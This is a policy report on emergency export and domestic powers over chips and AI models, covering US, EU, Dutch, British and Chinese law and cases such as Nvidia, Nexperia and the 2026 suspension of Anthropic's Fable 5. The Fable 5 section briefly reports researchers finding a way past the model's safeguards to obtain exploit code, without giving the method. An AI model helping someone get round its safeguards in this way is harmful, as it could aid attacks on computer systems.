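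In the European Union, a common list and decisions by member states together determine which exports need a licence. Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence for dual-use items on the list, and several of its articles also cover unlisted items. Article 4, the general catch-all, requires a licence for an unlisted item if the national authority informs the exporter that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction or, where the destination is under an arms embargo, for military use. An exporter that already knows of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

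Article 9 lets a member state prohibit the export of an unlisted dual-use item, or require a licence for it, on grounds of public security or human rights. The state must notify the Commission and the other members. Under Article 10, authorities in another member state can then use the first state's national control list to require a licence from one of their own exporters, if they inform the exporter that the item may be meant for a use of concern. One country's fast decision can therefore lead to controls in others without a new Union-wide law, but only if their national authorities choose to act.

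The Netherlands has used Article 9 for machines that make advanced chips. A Dutch minister can issue a ministerial regulation without a vote in parliament. One that took effect on 1 September 2023 required licences to export certain chipmaking equipment outside the Union. On 6 September 2024 the government announced that it was extending the requirement to more machines, and the extension took effect the next day. The regulation applies to a class of equipment and names neither China nor any company. In practice it affects very few firms, above all ASML, the world's leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits on to chips, so its effect is close to that of a direction to an individual company.

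China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, lets officials temporarily control goods, technologies and services that are not on the permanent control list. The State Council, China's cabinet, must approve these controls, in some cases together with the Central Military Commission. A temporary control can last up to two years, and before it expires officials must assess it and decide whether to end it, extend it or move the item to the permanent list. The commerce ministry used the power in 2023 on certain consumer drones, announcing the control on 31 July and applying it from 1 September.

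| Power | Trigger | Duration | Approval | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US list entry | National security or foreign policy | No fixed limit | Advance notice to two committees, with no vote | Ordinary administrative review excluded; constitutional claims remain |
| US temporary classification | Significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons | One year, renewable twice, and longer if the Under Secretary so finds | Commerce, with Defense and State | As above |
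| UK order for a permitted purpose | International obligation or a listed harm | No fixed limit | Stands unless either House rejects it | Ordinary judicial review |
| UK order for another purpose | No listed harm needed | Twelve months at most | Both Houses must vote for it | Ordinary judicial review |
| EU Article 4 notice | Suspected weapons use, or military use under an arms embargo | Depends on the notice | National authority | National courts |
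| EU Article 9 measure, as in the Netherlands | Public security or human rights | No fixed limit | National government, which notifies the Commission and other members | National courts, with questions of EU law going to the Court of Justice |
| Chinese temporary control | National security and interests | Up to two years, with an assessment before the period ends | State Council, sometimes with the Central Military Commission | Licence refusals go to an administrative review whose result is final |

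Britain subjects its export controls to ordinary judicial review, which suggests that a government can act fast without shutting out the courts. British judges tend to defer to ministers on national security, so a right to sue may change few decisions. Still, the American exemption looks like a choice Congress made. Speed alone doesn't seem to require it, because a court can hear a challenge while an order remains in force.

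### The entries for AI chips and model weights

In October 2022, the Bureau introduced two codes that cover the most important AI hardware. Code 3A090 covers advanced chips and the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them, and 4A090 covers computers and components that contain such chips. The codes define the chips partly by total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

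Both codes remain in force, but the countries they affect have changed. In June 2026, the regulations on paper still required a licence to send the strongest chips anywhere in the world. The November 2026 rule replaced that with a list of destinations. The list covers the country groups that include China and Russia, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Many buyers with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

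The same rule also applies to chips after delivery. Wherever the chips are going, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is roughly the output of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a widely used model from 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under the control if their owner later starts serving such customers. Besides this class-wide control, the Bureau can trigger the licence requirement for an individual company by sending it a letter informing it of the risk.

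The American entry for model weights lasted a much shorter time. In January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The rule also created code 4E091 for closed model weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published. The code applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a licence to send their weights to any country. It excluded weights that anyone could download, since American export regulations generally don't cover published information.

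*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes what happened next. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department under President Trump said in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. For the next year it took no formal step to rescind the rule, which stayed in the regulations.

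On 12 May 2026 the GAO concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the AI Diffusion Rule, partly because the government has five years to bring a case. A later administration could in principle have brought cases over exports that the current one was ignoring.

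The November 2026 rule ended the uncertainty by removing 4E091, so the American control list has had no entry for model weights as such since 19 November 2026. The United States had a class-wide control on the weights of the most capable closed models for 22 months, but officials never enforced it, so the episode gives no evidence about whether such a control would work. It does show that a ban provides little protection once the executive that administers it changes its mind, even if the legal text stays the same.

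### What would carry over to a ban at home

Much of this process would also work for activities that don't cross a border. A domestic statute could let a minister ban an activity by adding its description to a list, once two other departments have agreed. The ban could take effect on publication, with comments taken while it is in force, and expire after a year unless the minister publishes fresh evidence. The statute could also let a hospital or university covered by a broad description apply for a license to continue.

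This legal authority would not extend to domestic AI development. Export laws govern transfers across borders or to foreign persons, and some high-risk activities by a country's own citizens and companies, such as helping a foreign weapons programme. A company that buys chips in Texas, trains a model there and keeps the weights on its own machines has not exported anything. Even code 4E091, the most far-reaching of these controls, would have allowed that company to train a model of any size and run it in the United States.

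American export law also covers some conduct inside the country, through "deemed exports". If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign national in California, this counts as an export to that person's country. The Bureau could use this rule to keep some foreign engineers off a dangerous project. But the main chip controls exclude deemed exports, and the model-weights entry had a similar exclusion for permanent employees of companies from approved countries. The rule would also be a poor safety measure, because having only citizens as engineers doesn't make a training run less dangerous.

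The remote-access rule tests how far these statutes extend. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its regulations, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The new rule tries to restrict remote access without that bill, by controlling what happens to chips after export. If companies can seriously dispute the Bureau's power over computing services abroad, the legal basis for using the same Act against training at home would be far weaker.

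Legislators would also have less reason to repeat the procedural exemptions in a law banning AI development. American law has long given the executive unusual freedom in foreign affairs, and an export ban still lets domestic customers buy and use the product. A development ban would stop people from doing lawful work in their own country and leave them no home market. The difference is greatest for research. Under section 8, British ministers must justify an export order that interferes with scientific communication, whereas a domestic order under ControlAI's draft would make the research itself a crime. A drafter could not simply copy section 8 into such a law, because it would protect much of the activity the law was meant to ban.

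A ban is easier to enforce at a border than inside a country, because goods pass through customs and exporters file records that officials can compare with licences. The American rule of 2020 on military users added new filing requirements partly for this reason. A training run inside the country may leave no trace outside the data centre except its demand for electricity. To enforce a domestic ban against anyone who did not volunteer information, officials would first need another source of records. ControlAI's draft tries to create one with a register of data-centre customers.

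## What happened when fast powers were used on chips and AI models?

Between August 2022 and June 2026, the American government used "is informed" letters against Nvidia's best chips, a weaker Nvidia chip, chip-design software and two of Anthropic's AI models. A Dutch minister used an older emergency law on the chipmaker Nexperia. All five interventions took effect immediately, and governments withdrew or relaxed all but the one on Nvidia's best chips within a hundred days. Their stated reasons often had little to do with the original danger.

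### The letters to Nvidia in 2022

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it needed a licence to sell its A100 chip or the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. The government cited the risk of military use. Five days later Nvidia told investors that the requirement could affect about $400 million of its expected sales that quarter. AMD received a similar letter about its top chip but expected little loss.

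Within a week of the order, the government allowed Nvidia to continue developing the H100 and to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility for another year. Officials had apparently not realised, or not had time to consider, how much Nvidia's own work depended on China. A hasty order can hurt the regulator's own industry, though here a quick exemption repaired most of the damage.

The class-wide rule followed on 7 October, 42 days after the letter. It created the list entries for advanced chips and also covered chipmaking equipment and the work of Americans at some Chinese chip factories. The chip restrictions took effect on 21 October, before the public comment period closed on 12 December. Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, expected the rule to cut its sales by about $400 million in one quarter.

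This is the best example of a letter working as a stopgap until a rule was ready. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that private letters about chip exports to China have often come before broader public restrictions.

Nvidia responded by selling China slower versions of its chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rule in October 2023. The revision was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirements for its main data-centre chips applied immediately. Nvidia had planned around the published date and lost more than three weeks.

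### Letters that became part of a trade deal

The H20 was one of the slower chips Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

Nvidia first warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. It took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended on 27 April, mostly for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. The charge was smaller than Nvidia had warned because it could reuse some materials. It also missed out on $2.5 billion of H20 sales that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. These are Nvidia's own figures, but they come from its reports to investors, where exaggeration would carry legal risks. They cover the cost to Nvidia,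 not any security benefit.

In May the Bureau sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three companies that dominate chip-design software. Engineers use this software to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it, and Chinese designers depended heavily on the three suppliers. Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Synopsys, which earned about a sixth of its revenue in China, withdrew its financial forecasts and stopped selling there.

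The Bureau rescinded the software letters on 2 July, 40 days after sending the one to Cadence. The companies could sell again immediately, but some customers had already changed their plans. In September Synopsys reported a weak quarter, and its shares fell by more than a third in a day. Its chief executive said the restrictions had disrupted new design projects in China, but also blamed trouble at a large customer and some of the company's own product decisions. Nobody can therefore say how much of the fall the letter caused.

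Nvidia announced on 14 July that the government had promised to grant H20 licences. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, called the H20 control a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks with China. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked its removal to China's supply of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and Beijing had restricted in April. Neither claimed that the risk of a Chinese military supercomputer had gone away.

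In August President Trump confirmed that, in return for licences, Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. By late August Nvidia had received some licences but had shipped nothing under them, and the government had published no regulation to collect the money.

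The administration had a strategic argument as well as a commercial one. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology, and he described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the controls had mainly helped Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei by giving it a protected market. Critics, including 20 former officials and security experts who wrote to Lutnick in July, replied that the H20 was very good at running trained models and that selling it would strengthen China's AI.

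Beijing then undid much of the reversal's effect. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

The same thing happened with the H200, which is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by total processing performance. On 8 December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell it to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the proceeds. The conditions in the Bureau's new licence policy of January 2026 include independent testing in the United States and a cap on Chinese sales at half the volume sold to American customers. The government collects its share as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, which avoids the ban on export taxes. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that it had still earned nothing from H200 sales to China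 and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

American policy has since both eased and tightened. According to S&P Global (2026), by July the Bureau had added nobody to its export blacklist since October 2025, a gap that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, called the longest since 2008. The November rule on remote access then tightened controls. By late 2026 a Chinese firm could in principle buy an H200 under licence, while a large data centre abroad might need a licence to rent it the same chip.

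### Did the chip controls slow Chinese AI?

The controls made the best chips scarcer in China, but smugglers made up some of the shortfall. In a June 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on press reports, court cases and sellers' claims.

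Prosecutions give firmer evidence about individual schemes. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Its members replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Such cases prove that some chips got past the controls, but they can't show what share of smugglers were never caught. Smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support, so controls can still slow a buyer down even when some chips get through.

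Chinese factories did not fill the gap quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending his agency's policy, and outside analysts have published higher figures. Even those were far below Nvidia's output.

Some of the best evidence comes from Chinese developers, who have little reason to overstate the effects of American policy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that the embargo on advanced chips was. In a December 2025 technical report, DeepSeek attributed its model's narrower knowledge of the world partly to using less training compute than its leading rivals. These statements are fairly direct evidence that a shortage of computing power held back at least one strong Chinese laboratory.

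But DeepSeek is also the critics' best example. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, slower chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. The company made up for the weaker hardware partly with more efficient methods, which it published for anyone to use. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. A steady gap could mean that the controls stopped China from catching up or that they failed to push it further behind.

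Model developers can also copy some abilities without the chips used to create them. In distillation, a developer sends another company's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. If distillation is common, a small gap between Chinese and American models is weaker evidence about the role of chips than it seems.

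The controls probably slowed Chinese AI by some months and raised its costs. They may limit the number of models Chinese companies can train and run more than the quality of their best model, because a developer short of chips can still concentrate them on one project. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what would have happened without the controls. Officials also changed the rules so often that it is hard to separate the effects of a strict policy from those of its exceptions.

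### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order against Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had invoked before. The order barred any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

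The order was an individual direction to Nexperia, and it left the factories running. Its aim, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), was to keep Nexperia's products available in an emergency. The minister cited "serious governance shortcomings". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, he was worried about improper transfers out of the company and the loss of technology and production capacity that Europe might need.

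The Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, a court that hears disputes about how companies are run, held a closed hearing at almost the same time, on 1 October. The judges found "well founded reasons to doubt" Nexperia's management, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025), and suspended the company's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Wingtech. The public learned of the minister's order only on 12 October, and he wrote to parliament about it two days later.

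Wingtech was already on the American export blacklist when, on 29 September, the Bureau extended the blacklist's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, which would have included Nexperia. The Dutch court later found signs that Zhang, under the threat of these sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting his colleagues. The minister may therefore have been responding to real misconduct inside Nexperia that a fast American rule had helped to provoke.

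China retaliated on 4 October, before the Dutch order was public, by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Nexperia makes many of its silicon wafers in Europe but cuts and packages most of the chips in China, so the block stopped the supply that the Dutch order was meant to protect. Honda had to halt production of some cars, and companies including Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. In November Honda estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion.

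Beijing relaxed the export block after Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the end of October. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after making it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls the suspension "a constructive step" in response to China's goodwill over chip supplies. It doesn't say that Wingtech had fixed the problems at Nexperia.

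The company's Dutch headquarters and its Chinese unit kept fighting after the order was suspended. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and headquarters replied that the unit was ignoring its instructions. The court's measures stayed in force, so Zhang remained suspended. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber upheld his suspension and ordered a full investigation, which it expected could take more than six months.

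Since then, each side has turned to its own country's courts. *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (Global Times, 2026) reported on 1 September that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of assets held by Nexperia and an affiliate. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reported that Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, whom it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China. In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Wingtech told investors that it would appeal and that the ruling had no force in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026).

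Wingtech has suffered large losses, but it is hard to say how much of them the Dutch measures caused. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier, and that its revenue fell 94%. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, blames the Dutch, but Wingtech had also been selling its large device-assembly business, which would have cut its revenue anyway. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* reports that Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value in the year to mid-November.

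The minister's defenders can point out that the judges, who heard evidence from both sides, have repeatedly found reasons for concern about how Zhang ran the company. If technology was leaving Nexperia, a delay of a few weeks might have made the loss permanent. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly inside the Netherlands, but a weaker one for the order itself, because the court could already suspend the chief executive, and its measures have lasted longer than the minister's.

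The minister also seems to have underestimated how much of Nexperia's supply chain he could not control. He could freeze decisions in Nijmegen, but the Chinese government controlled the step that turned wafers into finished chips. Before using a fast power on a company like this, a government needs to know which of the company's operations another government could stop in return.

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

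Anthropic released two AI models on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later the company switched both off worldwide, and it restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

A government order caused the suspension. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

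The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off access for all users because it could not reliably check their nationality as they logged in. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have suited the company politically. Even so, it was the obvious way to obey an order that took effect on a Friday evening and carried criminal penalties.

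The Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards was the trigger. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Every model it tried could also write the one piece of exploit code in the report. If these results are right, an attacker with access to one of those weaker models could still find the flaws and write the exploit code after Fable 5 was switched off.

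Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this conclusion, but others agreed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions within two days. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published its own evaluation, so the public evidence comes mainly from one side.

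#### The legal authority

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows an "is informed" letter where goods might reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used Section 4817(b)(1) before.

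The letter did not fit either provision well. The risk of diversion to Chinese or Russian spies might justify requiring licences for users in or connected with those countries, but Lutnick's requirement also covered users such as a Canadian programmer or a British hospital. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls that reach unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military use.

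A more basic problem is that using Fable 5 may not count as an export. Users send it questions and receive answers, while the model weights stay on servers in the United States. The Bureau had long held that using remote software, like renting computing power, was not an export. Commerce might answer that distillation lets a user extract some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a stretch, since the Bureau doesn't treat sharing a finished program with foreigners inside the country as a controlled release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

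No court decided the matter. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs engineers in Canada, sued on 23 June. It dropped the case in July after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). As a result, no judgment prevents Commerce from using the same theory against another company.

#### Warning and consultation

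Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. The administration said Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked the company to withdraw the model voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had described the evidence only orally.

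Kessler later told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy have a say in ordinary export licences, so a ban affecting every foreign user received less review by other departments than a licence for a single shipment would. When a member of Congress asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risk and denied that it was "based on a phone call".

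Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked for that evaluation. In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested them, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later, so at least one critic of the order objected to how the government had used its power to stop a model, not to the power itself.

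Anthropic similarly wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could have come closer to that under existing law by using temporary classification, as it had for the image-analysis software in 2020, and publishing the technical features that made a model dangerous. Other developers would then have known whether their own models were covered.

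#### How the order ended

On 26 June Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff, use Mythos 5, but Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government and work with officials on the release of future models, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. The company also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which still slightly inconveniences ordinary users.

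Most of the other losses are unknown. Anthropic gave no figure for lost revenue in either of its public statements. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", but a company asking a judge for urgent help has a strong incentive to use such language. Organisations in allied countries that were using the models for cyber defence also lost access, and the partial release of 26 June went to American organisations first.

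Defenders of the order can make a decent case from the same facts. Anthropic itself describes the model underneath Fable 5 as better at exploiting software flaws than any other. Officials who learned of one way past the safeguards could not know that evening whether there were worse ones. They stopped access, examined the problem with the company and restored the service with a stronger filter in less than three weeks. Passing a statute would have taken far longer, and a voluntary request had reportedly failed.

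The strength of this defence depends on what the government knew by the following week. If officials had confirmed by then that older models could do the same, the remaining days of the suspension added very little safety, and the negotiation was about Anthropic's future behaviour. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and could hardly risk an open conflict with an administration able to switch off its products. The two sides had also been fighting since the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, which led some observers to suspect that the government had singled it out.

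The order also affected companies it was not addressed to. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said such a process should not become permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind safety testing but disliked the government "picking the customers". Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew the Bureau had tools to limit their models if they did not cooperate with the supposedly voluntary testing scheme Trump had set up on 2 June.

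### What made governments change course

The table compares how long each order lasted before the government relaxed it, and what had changed by then.

| Order | First relaxation | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's A100 and H100, 26 August 2022 | Within a week, for development and logistics only | Officials exempted some of Nvidia's own work; the sales restriction became a general rule after 42 days |
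| Nvidia's H20, 9 April 2025 | 96 days, when the government promised licences | A trade truce with China; the government later asked for 15% of revenue |
| Chip-design software, 23 May 2025 | 40 days, when the Bureau rescinded the letters | The same trade truce |
| Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | 50 days, when the minister suspended the order | China had relaxed its block on chip exports |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | 14 days for some users of Mythos 5, 18 days for both models | A new filter, and promises from Anthropic about future models |

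Officials decided when to end each of these orders, usually after a negotiation. No court struck one down, and none expired. The American letters had no expiry date, and the Dutch order still had more than ten months to run. The invented example, in which officials lift a mistaken ban after 28 days, therefore looks optimistic for three of the five cases, even though their governments had strong commercial reasons to hurry.

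Bargaining over a ban causes more trouble when the ban rests on a claim of danger than when it is ordinary trade policy. A president might reasonably allow the sale of a second-rate chip if the United States could get rare-earth magnets in return. But a chip that could help a hostile army in April can still do so in July, even if the supply of magnets has improved. Once companies and foreign governments have seen officials trade away a ban they had justified as a safety measure, they have less reason to believe the next claim of danger and more reason to respond to a safety order by offering a deal.

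The Anthropic case comes closest to bargaining over the danger itself, because the company changed the safeguard that had failed. A statute could build on that by requiring the minister to list in the order the specific changes that would end it. Anthropic would then have had a technical task from the first day, and the minister would have found it harder to add unrelated demands later.

Retaliation followed where the target was backed by a powerful government. China stopped Nexperia's exports and restricted rare earths, and both measures hurt industries that were not involved in the original dispute. Nobody retaliated over Fable 5, though the order cut off users in every country. Unless it also hit a foreign-owned laboratory or data centre, a domestic ban on AI development would probably provoke less retaliation than a ban on chip exports, because it would mainly restrict the country's own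 companies.

Each order was quick to withdraw, but withdrawal repaired much more of the damage in some cases than in others. Fable 5's users got their model back the next day. Nvidia had already written off $4.5 billion, and China's government was urging Nvidia's customers there to buy from Huawei. Nexperia was still split in two a year after the Dutch minister suspended his order. An order to switch off a service is therefore the easiest kind to undo if it is short-lived, while an order that breaks a supply chain gives both sides time to build a replacement.

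## What can governments already ban at home, and where does the law stop them?

Only Britain has a statute that would let ministers ban AI training, release and deployment for everyone in the country within hours, but only in a grave emergency. The American government has several narrower powers, most of which depend on a foreign threat or supplier. The European Commission can restrict one developer's model at a time. Free-speech law also limits these powers, most strictly in the United States, where computer code can count as speech.

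The table shows how far each power could support a class-wide ban. It leaves out export controls, which don't apply to a company that trains and runs its model inside the country.

| Power | Ban on training | Ban on releasing weights | Ban on offering models to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Only with a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property | Doubtful, because information is exempt | Possible for foreign models, though the same exemption may apply |
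| US Commerce Department's power over foreign technology | Not for American developers | Doubtful, for the same reason | Possible for suppliers from a few named countries |
| US Defense Production Act | Perhaps indirectly, by controlling who gets chips | No clear power | No clear power |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, for 30 days at a time | Yes, for 30 days at a time | Yes, for 30 days at a time |
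| UK telecoms directions | No | No | Only inside telecoms networks |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | Probably not | One provider at a time | One provider at a time |

### American powers that depend on a foreign threat

Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

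The president can act at once and without a vote in Congress, but the Act requires the president to consult Congress where possible and report to it immediately. An emergency lasts a year, and the president can renew it by publishing a notice. The first one, which President Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis, is still in force more than four decades later.

A president could use IEEPA to stop American data centres from renting chips to Chinese companies. The Biden administration took a step in that direction in January 2024 when, as Bullock and colleagues describe, it proposed that cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report any who might train a model useful for cyberattacks. IEEPA is much harder to use against an American company that trains a model at home with American money. Officials might point to a foreign shareholder, since the Act covers "any interest",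 but they would still have to show that the threat came substantially from abroad, which is hard to do when the danger begins in an American laboratory.

Congress also added an exemption for information to IEEPA in 1988, through an amendment by Representative Howard Berman. The Treasury then claimed that it could still prohibit dealings in works that were unfinished at the time of the deal, so Congress passed a broader version in 1994. Under that version, the president may not restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of informational materials, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Congress's examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds. In *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc*, a federal appeals court treated the exemption as a limit on the president's authority, so declaring a more serious emergency wouldn't remove it.

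It is unclear whether model weights count as "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts. Weights can be stored on the same disc as a film, which suggests that they do. But people can't read weights, and Congress's examples are mostly things that people read, watch or hear. Bullock and colleagues regard the question as open. If the exemption does cover weights, a president couldn't use IEEPA to stop Americans from downloading an open model from China.

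The closest precedent went against the government. In August 2020 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to order a ban on dealings with TikTok, a video app with a Chinese owner. Two federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions, largely because the Act exempts the kind of information TikTok's users were exchanging. In 2024 Congress passed a separate law to force a sale. The owner of a foreign chatbot could make TikTok's argument too, because a chatbot also sends its users text and pictures.

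In February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA doesn't let the president impose tariffs. Trump had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" importation, but the majority noted that none of the nine verbs granting the president's powers refers to tariffs or duties. The ruling leaves the power to prohibit intact, and the majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of proper uses. A president can therefore still use IEEPA to ban imports of a foreign chip.

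Chief Justice Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they accept that it gave the executive a power of great economic or political importance. The government argued that emergency statutes should be an exception because Congress writes them broadly on purpose. Roberts disagreed, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two justices joined this part of his opinion. Three others reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way, and three dissented. The argument for an exception is still weak, since a majority rejected a very similar one in a 2023 case about student loans.

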